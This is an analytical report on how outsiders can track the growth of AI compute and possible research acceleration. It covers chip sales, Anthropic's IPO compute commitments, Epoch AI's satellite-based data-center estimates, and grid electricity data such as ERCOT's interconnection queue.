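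Reporting periods also differ. Broadcom's third fiscal quarter ends around the start of August, two months before the end of the calendar quarter for which Google reports its capex. Chips that Broadcom has shipped may then sit unused until a server, a building or a power connection is ready. Estimating the total stock also requires deciding when old chips drop out of use. Epoch AI publishes a central figure for each of its estimates, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

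Orders further up the supply chain are visible too, though less clearly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, publishes its sales every month, but the total also includes processors for phones and laptops. Nvidia reports each quarter how much it has committed to buy from its suppliers. An increase could mean that Nvidia expects to sell more chips, that memory has become more expensive, or that it is reserving factory capacity further ahead.

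### How quickly capacity is growing

At 2.5-fold growth a year, the new computing capacity sold per quarter doubles about every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. They see some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull between two generations of chips.

The nine-month doubling time is for quarterly additions, while the seven-month figure quoted earlier is for the total stock. The stock has grown by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate, and its doubling time will lengthen to nine months. So whether an outsider should consider a seven-month doubling of the stock unusually fast depends on the baseline. It would match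 the average since 2022, but in a few years it could be a sign that growth had picked up.

One quarter of data from one supplier is even harder to interpret. Broadcom's compute shipments doubled in three months, which would be a sixteenfold rise if it continued for a year. Nothing in the data suggests that Google suddenly needed that much more compute for research. The shift to a more powerful chip explains part of the jump, and Google also sells TPU capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic. A sustained change in the growth of all suppliers' sales would be better evidence, but it takes several quarters to distinguish that from an ordinary product cycle.

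Even a perfect count of H100-equivalents would leave out much of what matters for running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

H100-equivalents are based on peak speed, but a chip running a language model often operates far below its peak. To produce each new token, it must read large amounts of data from memory, including the model's parameters and a record of the text so far, which grows large when an agent works on a long task. Faster memory, more memory and better connections between chips can therefore raise output even when peak speed stays the same. Epoch AI built an index of how well different chips perform at inference and combined it with its data on chip sales.

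The two figures imply that the average unit of compute became about 1.8 times as good at running agents within a year. A lab that relies on AI systems to do its research would gain research labor from this improvement, but a count of H100-equivalents would not reflect the gain. Two labs with the same number of H100-equivalents could differ by almost that factor in how many agents they can run, if one has newer chips. The estimate describes what the world's chips could do if their owners used them for agents, so an outsider cannot use it to determine how many agents are running or whether they work on research.

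### Anthropic's purchase commitments

A lab's purchase commitments reflect its own plans, whereas capital spending and chip sales combine the plans of many companies. Anthropic's commitments have become public through its plan to sell shares, but the published totals range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion.

The lowest figure is in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), published in late September, before Anthropic made its prospectus public. The public version of October 26 left the grand total blank, and journalists added up the parts in different ways. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion is $417 billion for deals that start in 2026 and 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for later capacity.

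Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, started from at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Four suppliers accounted for $389.9 billion of this: Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips (up to $120.5 billion). Leases for computing equipment brought Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion. The figures add up if he included one lease worth $125.2 billion over five years and the full $150 billion for later capacity. Forlini mentions the same lease but seems to have left it out of her total.

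Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document and put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, without listing the parts. Adding the lease and the SpaceX deals to Forlini's total gives a similar figure, $788 billion to $813 billion. But some of the SpaceX money may already be in her $417 billion, so the match could be a coincidence.

Anthropic's first amended filing gave the previously blank figure as $895.4 billion, which covers purchases and leases, including contracts signed after September 30. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a further amendment on November 10 raised this to $900.9 billion.

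| Date in 2026 | Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | $518 billion | PYMNTS | Earlier version of the prospectus |
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | Forlini | Deals starting in 2026–2027, plus capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
| October 26 | up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus equipment leases |
| October 28 | roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Not itemized |
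| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, updated |

The commitments reported in these headlines rose by almost three quarters in six weeks. The totals from $542 billion to roughly $800 billion all describe one document, so the difference of about $250 billion comes from how the commitments were counted. Some of the growth was real. For example, the minimum that Anthropic owes Google rose by $6.8 billion between the first two public versions of the filing. The official total of $900.9 billion may be too low. Sean notes that Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. If the official total leaves it out as well, the full amount is over $1 trillion.

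The $900.9 billion total runs until 2045, so it is a poor indicator of current spending. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. After those first 12 months, the average is about $117 billion a year through 2030, compared with a current rate of about $39 billion a year.

Anthropic has committed to spend $70.7 billion on compute over the next 12 months, well below what it would spend if its recent growth continued. Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate it would spend roughly $100 billion. But the contracts only set a minimum, and Anthropic can rent more, as it did in the third quarter. Neither the gap nor the $900.9 billion is good evidence of a change in the pace of its research.

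The commitments also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. If it spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel part of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver that part of the capacity. The first SpaceX contract is much looser. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that it was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, or $1.25 billion a month. But either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic could therefore be sure of only about three months of capacity, and SpaceX of only about $3.75 billion in revenue.

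Adding Anthropic's commitments to other indicators can count the same compute several times. Its promise to pay Amazon $110 billion makes up about 19 percent of AWS's backlog, the value of contracts that AWS has yet to fulfill. When Amazon buys chips to meet that promise, the purchase becomes part of Amazon's capex, and both the chip designer and the chip manufacturer record a sale. These figures are difficult to trace back to one contract because, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out, suppliers tend to report their largest deals only as part of a total.

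### Other reasons for spending to rise

Customer demand can explain much of Anthropic's spending. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368 percent from a year earlier, while compute costs were up 300 percent. Compute costs fell from 251 percent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 percent.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute bill grew by 77 percent and its revenue by only 47 percent. But revenue had grown much faster than the compute bill in the quarter before, and from the first quarter to the third, revenue rose about 3.6-fold and the compute bill about 2.9-fold. The third quarter therefore looks more like a company catching up with customer demand, and paying a premium to do it quickly, than a lab starting to put much more compute into research. The figures don't rule out some rise in research compute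 as well.

Customer demand across the AI industry may be growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and growing roughly tenfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, and better software lets each chip produce more tokens. But if demand is growing anywhere near that fast, customers alone could absorb all of the new capacity. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more compute than cloud providers were willing to sell it. When supply is this tight, a lab that needs more chips for research may not get them, and its purchases will understate its demand.

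Competition gives companies a reason to buy compute before they have customers for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what its revenue will be. It may lose customers to competitors if it buys too little, or be unable to pay if it buys too much. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the growth it considers possible. A larger commitment may therefore mean only that this forecast has improved. Hyperscalers face a similar choice. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the company's spending to investors as a response to a "once in a lifetime opportunity", and said AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

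Capital spending also depends on financing. The four hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, fell to $62 billion over the past 12 months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. They now have to rely more on savings, borrowing and outside partners. Anthropic has about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Forlini reports that its suppliers could provide a lot more financing, including $42 billion from Broadcom and $20 billion from Google. Easy financing lets companies order more hardware whether or not research is speeding up. If lenders became nervous, capex could fall sharply while research inside the labs continued to accelerate.

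Expectations are the most awkward rival cause because they may be about research itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as the plan of a company that intends to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. Such a company's commitments would rise even if the acceleration never came. They would be decent evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, and those beliefs are some evidence about research because the leaders know much more than outsiders do. But the leaders also have to sell shares, and they can be wrong.

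Hyperscaler capex is also a weak indicator of what happens inside any one lab because it is so large. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the four companies' quarterly capex rose by about $38 billion, while Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter was under $10 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since capex buys assets and the compute bill mostly covers renting them. But a lab of that size could double its research compute and change the hyperscaler total by less than it moves in an ordinary quarter. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute doesn't go to frontier labs. The lab's own compute bill, corrected for price and compared with its revenue over several quarters, would be a better indicator.

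## Data-center construction seen from satellites and permits

Companies report capital spending as one total, but outsiders can observe individual data centers in satellite photographs, which anyone can buy. Epoch AI combines these photographs with permits and company statements to estimate how much compute each large site holds. In late 2026, its database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the most power that the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads brought the sites' total capacity to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

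A photograph shows a data center's cooling equipment but not its chips, so most of the compute figures in the database depend on a series of estimates, each based on the one before.

### Finding a site and measuring its cooling

Researchers usually have a lead before they look at any images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists news stories, company announcements, other databases and social media posts as starting points. After reading about Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, the researchers looked through images of Madison County and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident, including two belonging to Amazon and Microsoft that they noticed while looking for part of a Meta campus.

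From above, a data center can look like a warehouse, so Epoch AI looks for rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

Permits add details that images lack. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centers normally need an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the match is becoming less reliable at the largest sites. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. But a permit describes what a company may build, which can differ from what is there. In May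 2026 the energy-data company Cleanview counted about 59 gas turbines in images of the power plant that serves Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceX's AI division. The plant's permanent permit covered 41 other turbines, none of which were in place yet.

The next step is to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Epoch AI compared the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

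Two formulas convert cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to the computing equipment's power, or IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies. In this model, cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so the Omaha building has about 175 to 210 MW of IT power.

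Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment fails if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once applied its formula for cooling towers to a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch AI relies on permits, generators and roofs instead. Its rule of thumb is that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete.

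Epoch AI then estimates construction costs at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking. The $35 billion quoted earlier for New Carlisle comes from this rate, not from Amazon's accounts, so it does not independently verify what Amazon spent.

### Converting power to compute

The conversion from power to compute depends on which chips are inside:

H100-equivalents = (IT power ÷ IT power per chip) × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the peak speed of an H100)

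The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server, the network and other computing equipment. If a company hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI assumes that the site contains whatever chips the owner was buying about one quarter before the site opened.

OpenAI's disclosed power capacity was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts (kW) of IT power, so a fleet made up only of H100s would have contained 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2.09 kW per chip but is 2.53 times as fast, so it needs about 0.83 kW to do the work of one H100. A fleet made up only of GB200s would have matched 2.3 million H100s.

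OpenAI had a mixture of old and new chips. Epoch AI assumed that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time and estimated 1.74 million, or about 1.1 kW each, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI is about 90 percent confident that it meant IT power. If it meant facility power, the estimate would fall to just over 1 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which supports the higher figure.

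| | IT power | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all sites, end of 2025 | 1,900 MW | Mostly Nvidia, several generations | 1.74 million | 1.1 kW |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1.02 million | 0.8 kW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Horinger, China | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |

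Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Huawei Horinger* provide the figures for the individual sites. A megawatt supports about two and a half times as much compute in Abilene as in Horinger, so an analyst who used 1.1 kW for every site would overestimate one site's compute by almost a factor of two and underestimate another's by a quarter.

The ratio of power to compute also changes over time. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.9 kW each. Over the next two years, its power grew less than tenfold while its compute grew about 17-fold.

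### The Abilene campus in dated images

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a data-center project involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The campus has eight similar buildings, and its developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each holds 50,000 Nvidia chips. The compute per building is therefore fairly certain, and the main question is when each building began operating.

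| Date | Evidence | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars parked neatly outside; trucks and construction equipment remain at Building 2 | 127,000 |
| December 24, 2025 | A state filing gives this date for completing the interior of Building 2 | 255,000 |
| March 24, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete but have fewer cars outside | 255,000 |
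| May 23, 2026 | Estimated start of Buildings 3 and 4 | 509,000 |
| September 10, 2026 | Oracle says it has delivered six buildings with 618 MW | 764,000 |
| November 1, 2026 | Estimated start of Buildings 7 and 8 | 1,019,000 |

The table contains Epoch AI's revised figures. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operational. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above for a month, and the published estimate for the campus had been twice the true figure.

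The newest estimate could be wrong in the same way. The latest satellite image is from July, when Buildings 7 and 8 had roofs but workers were still fitting them out. Epoch AI assumed they would start operating in November. It based this on Building 8, which looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, when Building 3 seemed to need about seven more months. So a quarter of the million H100-equivalents now attributed to Abilene is inferred from a comparison between two buildings, without a recent image or a statement from Oracle to confirm it.

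### Coverage and errors

Epoch AI estimates that its Frontier Data Centers database covered 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. It misses many sites under 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of compute. When the database launched in November 2025, it had 13 sites and covered about 15 percent, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Much of the growth in its published totals therefore comes from finding more sites. Following the same sites over time is a better way to detect a change in the pace of construction than comparing those totals.

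For any one site, Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Where it could compare its cooling model with other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data.

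Later disclosures are a better test, and the size estimates have been fairly accurate. In August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI counted 121 in September and reached the same figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that SpaceX's stock-market filing later described a first cluster there with 210 MW, which Epoch AI takes to be server power. At New Carlisle, the head of Amazon's cloud division said in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running, close to the estimate for the seven buildings then in operation. The error was larger for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, where Epoch AI cut its projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert explained that several buildings did not contain the AI chips it had assumed.

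Forecasts of when sites will open have been too optimistic. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Its later estimates put the dates at March for New Carlisle, June for Colossus 2 and November for Abilene. Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power in late 2026 and was probably still short of 1 GW of facility power. Outsiders who treat such forecasts as the normal pace will keep mistaking ordinary construction delays for slowdowns.

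Company announcements can be even more optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also delayed the first phase's opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent test of the method, but the Ajman images are easy to check.

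Satellite images also indicated Colossus 2's capacity more accurately than Elon Musk's announcement in January 2026 that it had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI had counted only 350 MW of cooling at the site. SpaceX's filing describes two clusters with a combined 430 MW, and Epoch AI thinks the second did not start until April.

### The growth of the largest site

Gaps in the database affect the record for the largest single site less than they affect the total, because the world's largest data center is hard to miss. Epoch AI found that this record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, held 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Colossus 2 passed a million in mid-2026.

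The series shows no clear break. Epoch AI fitted its trend to ten records up to mid-2026. Extended to early December, the trend line gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.475 million by then.

A moderate change would be hard to detect with so few points. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an earlier dataset, had found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. That figure falls inside the simulated range, so the two results don't establish that growth has sped up.

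The record is also likely to grow unevenly. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that the record will then rise from 2.0 million to 3.5 million H100-equivalents in six weeks, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, overtakes one of Google's. Both sites were already under construction in mid-2026, even though the record could look as if it stalled for a long time and then suddenly accelerated.

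Satellite images show only part of the growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the largest site's power capacity at ten months and for its compute at seven, which implies that compute per watt at the record sites has been rising by about 40 percent a year. Photographs of cooling equipment can confirm the growth in power, but the estimated rise in compute per watt depends on what Epoch AI assumes about the chips.

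### What an image cannot show

Satellite photographs don't show whether a finished building contains chips, so analysts look for indirect signs, such as parked cars, although the Federation of American Scientists notes that cars only show that staff are probably there. At Horinger, Epoch AI inferred from colored smears on some of the cooling fans that the fans were turning and the building was in operation. Images taken during construction can also help, because the foundations sometimes show how many rows of servers the builders plan to install.

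The type of chip is also hidden. A building in Abilene with 103 MW of IT power holds recent Nvidia chips equivalent to 127,000 H100s. If it were filled with H100s instead, it would hold about 71,000 and could look the same from outside. A company could therefore add a lot of compute without new construction by replacing the old chips in an existing building with new ones.

Ordinary satellite images also can't show how busy the chips are. Epoch AI says that data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so a site could raise its power use by a quarter or more without adding cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that thermal images might help, since they show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can take such images at a resolution of 3.5 meters. If the method works, it could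 distinguish idle buildings from active ones and perhaps show large changes in activity.

Even then, observers could not tell from the heat what the chips were doing, or for which company. Moving chips in Abilene from serving customers to research would not change the satellite images. OpenAI once planned to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 GW but chose to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the neighboring site.

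## Electricity contracts and power use

A busy chip draws more power than an idle one, so electricity use is a guide to how hard a data center's chips are working, which a satellite image can't show. But when a news report describes a 500 MW data center, the figure could be the power a developer has requested from the grid, the power a utility has agreed to supply, the capacity of the equipment on site, or the power the site actually draws. Only the last depends on what the chips are doing, and it is the hardest of the four to find.

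| Quantity | Who publishes it | How often | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Grid operators and utilities | Monthly in Texas | Developers file several requests for one project |
| Contracted | Utilities, usually as a total for many customers | Often with quarterly earnings | Customers may not use the power for years |
| Installed | Researchers such as Epoch AI, and some companies | When new images, permits or statements appear | Idle equipment counts as much as busy equipment |
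| Drawn | Grid operators and statistical agencies, as totals | Monthly in Texas, yearly or less often for countries | Totals combine many companies and many kinds of computing |

### Requests for projects that nobody will build

By August 2026, developers had asked to connect about 474 GW of new demand to the Texas grid, up from 48 GW in 2023. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* that this is more than five times the state's record peak demand. The requests include other large customers, although she attributes all of them to data centers. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* put the data centers' share at about 77 percent in November 2025, when the queue held 226 GW.

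If that share still holds, data centers account for about 365 GW. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Building all of them would therefore cost about $11 trillion, or 15 years of capital spending by the four largest hyperscalers at their 2026 rate.

The industry calls the excess "ghost demand", and it can arise without dishonesty. A developer can cheaply request power at several possible sites and build on only one. Queue position can also determine who gets connected first, so a developer that waits for full funding may end up behind a more speculative project. Reuters' *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026) describes the same problem across the middle of the country, where data centers have requested roughly as much electricity as all American homes use.

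Duplicate requests distort the growth of the queue as well as its size. Suppose ten developers each plan one 500 MW campus and file two requests for it, so the queue holds 10 GW. If they become worried about getting power and file six requests each, the queue grows to 30 GW, although they still plan to build only 5 GW.

The Texas queue includes some requests that the grid operator, ERCOT, has declined to approve. According to the monthly overview that ERCOT (2026) published in July, any part of a project's load that its review doesn't approve goes back among the projects that have submitted no studies. It stays there until ERCOT finds a way to connect it or the customer cancels.

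The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in August 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. The queue isn't a good measure of computing capacity, even though the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling at nearly the same rate, because a change in the rules can shrink it without affecting any real project. After Exelon, which owns several electric utilities, began requiring firmer commitments from developers, its total of "high probability" data-center load fell by 40 percent to 11 GW. Howland (2026) reports in *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%* that the company credits its transmission service agreements with weeding out speculative projects.

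A similar drop may occur in Texas. Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that the governor called for an audit of every data center in the queue, which led ERCOT to delay its next review. If the audit removes 200 GW of requests, an outsider who uses the queue as an indicator of AI progress would wrongly conclude that progress had collapsed.

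### From contracts to actual use

Contracts are better evidence than requests because a developer that has put up collateral loses money if it withdraws. But a contract usually covers the most power a site may eventually draw, and the site may take years to reach that level. Technology companies also sign contracts to buy the output of power plants, which may be far from their data centers. These contracts show roughly how much electricity a company expects to need, but not necessarily where it will use it.

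Installed capacity can mean either IT power or facility power. Each building at Abilene has about 103 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI puts its facility power at 147 MW, a figure it chose from six estimates between 139 and 190 MW. An analyst who mistook facility power for IT power would overestimate the building's computing capacity by more than 40 percent.

If an Abilene building ran at its full 147 MW all year, it would use about 1.29 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours). At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, it would use 0.8 to 1.0 TWh. Operators can also change how much power their chips use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes engineers who limited each chip to 1,020 watts to fit its rack's power budget. Raising such a limit would increase a site's power use without adding hardware.

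Weather also affects power use because cooling takes more power on hot days. Google's data centers had an average PUE (total power divided by the power used by computing equipment) of 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak. A heat wave could therefore raise a site's draw by perhaps 10 percent while its chips did the same work.

ERCOT publishes a rare direct comparison of how much power large customers are allowed to draw with how much they use. By June 2026, it had allowed them to draw up to 8,926 MW. Each customer's highest draw during the month added up to 3,966 MW, or 44 percent of the allowed amount. The customers didn't all peak at the same moment, so their highest combined draw was probably lower.

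ERCOT's figures cover all large loads, not only data centers, and some of the approved sites are unfinished or still being equipped, so the figures don't mean that Texas data centers run at 44 percent of capacity. But they do show that the queue is a poor measure of current use. The June peak was slightly lower than May's, in a year when requests more than doubled.

Grid data can also miss electricity that a site generates for itself. Abilene and Colossus 2 in Memphis both have gas turbines. ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) reports that new power generation located alongside large customers has risen markedly in Texas since late 2025.

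If a site uses 300 MW and generates 200 MW of it with its own turbines, the grid supplies the other 100 MW. If the turbines then stop for maintenance, the site's draw from the grid triples even though its computing load has not changed. An outsider would need data on the turbines' output as well as the grid draw to avoid mistaking this for a surge in computing.

### National and annual statistics

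The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that the world's data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). This implies current use of about 500 TWh a year, an average of 57 GW. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15 percent a year, or about 75 TWh in the first year.

Suppose a lab starts using an extra 500 MW for research on October 1, about a quarter of OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. By the end of the year, it would have used an extra 1.1 TWh. That is about 0.2 percent of the world's annual data center electricity use and 1.5 percent of a normal year's growth in that use, far too little to stand out. If the lab instead diverted the power from serving customers, the total would not change.

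Estimates of the total are also much less precise than they need to be. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. Its scenarios range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent, or roughly 520 to 840 TWh if total US consumption is the same in each. The IEA figure and the main Berkeley figure can both be right only if the US accounts for almost two thirds of the world's data-center electricity use by 2030.

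The Berkeley researchers calculate these numbers from expected shipments of computing equipment and a model of how much electricity each device will use, not from electricity meters. This method is sensible when meter data are missing, but the result can't independently confirm an estimate based on chip sales, because an error in the shipment figures could affect both.

Many of the machines in the national totals have nothing to do with frontier labs. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) points out that an earlier Berkeley report counted telecom sites and small businesses' server rooms as data centers. The total depends heavily on which sites are included. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives 176 TWh for US data centers in 2023, while a Harvard-led study estimated that 403 of them use about 82 TWh a year. The 176 TWh figure was more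 than two years old when the research service used it in January 2026.

Regional figures can be more revealing. Grist's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) reports that data centers' share of the state's electricity use rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent within a decade, and that they account for 96 percent of the growth in its electricity sales since 2020. In a state like this, a sudden change in electricity sales would probably reflect a change at data centers, but the sales figures wouldn't show which company was responsible or whether the power was used for AI or ordinary cloud computing.

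The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is trying to replace some of these estimates with measurements. In March 2026, it announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked 196 companies to each report on at least one data center, so a company could take part without covering all its sites.

In November the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. It expects 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027 with data for 2026. It's unclear from the notice whether companies would have to respond, but Senator Warren's office (2026) had earlier released a letter in which the agency's head said he planned a mandatory survey. The EIA would publish only aggregate results, which would give researchers a much better baseline but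 wouldn't let them track a single lab from month to month.

Federal regulators have approved a proposal that requires utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A registry could help separate real projects from ghost demand. An observer would need to know how a site's power use changes over time to learn what the chips are doing.

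### The pattern of a training run

Thousands of chips work in step to train a large model. Each chip processes its own share of the data, and then the chips exchange results before the next round. They draw less power during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power draw of an H100 can fall by 80 percent almost instantly during training. If most of the chips in a data center are working on one training run, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with theirs.

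A simplified example shows why this is distinctive. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each spend half their time at 1 kW and half at 0.5 kW. If they all switch together, the site's power use swings between 50 and 100 MW. If they switch independently, as chips answering unrelated questions roughly do, the changes mostly cancel out and power use stays near 75 MW, with a standard deviation of 0.25 kW × √100,000, or about 0.08 MW.

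Power engineers worry about large swings in data centers' power use because they can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites a Texas reliability official who compared AI data centers to steel mills, which have "very fast, very large ramps". *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second. The paper's own load patterns come from a model because measurements from the newest generation of data centers were not public.

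Someone who could measure a site's power several times a second might therefore recognize a large training run and perhaps tell when it started and stopped. Ordinary electricity data are too coarse for this, because a 15-minute average covers about 900 cycles at that frequency and smooths out the swings. The utility or the data center's operator could install faster instruments, but outsiders rarely see those measurements.

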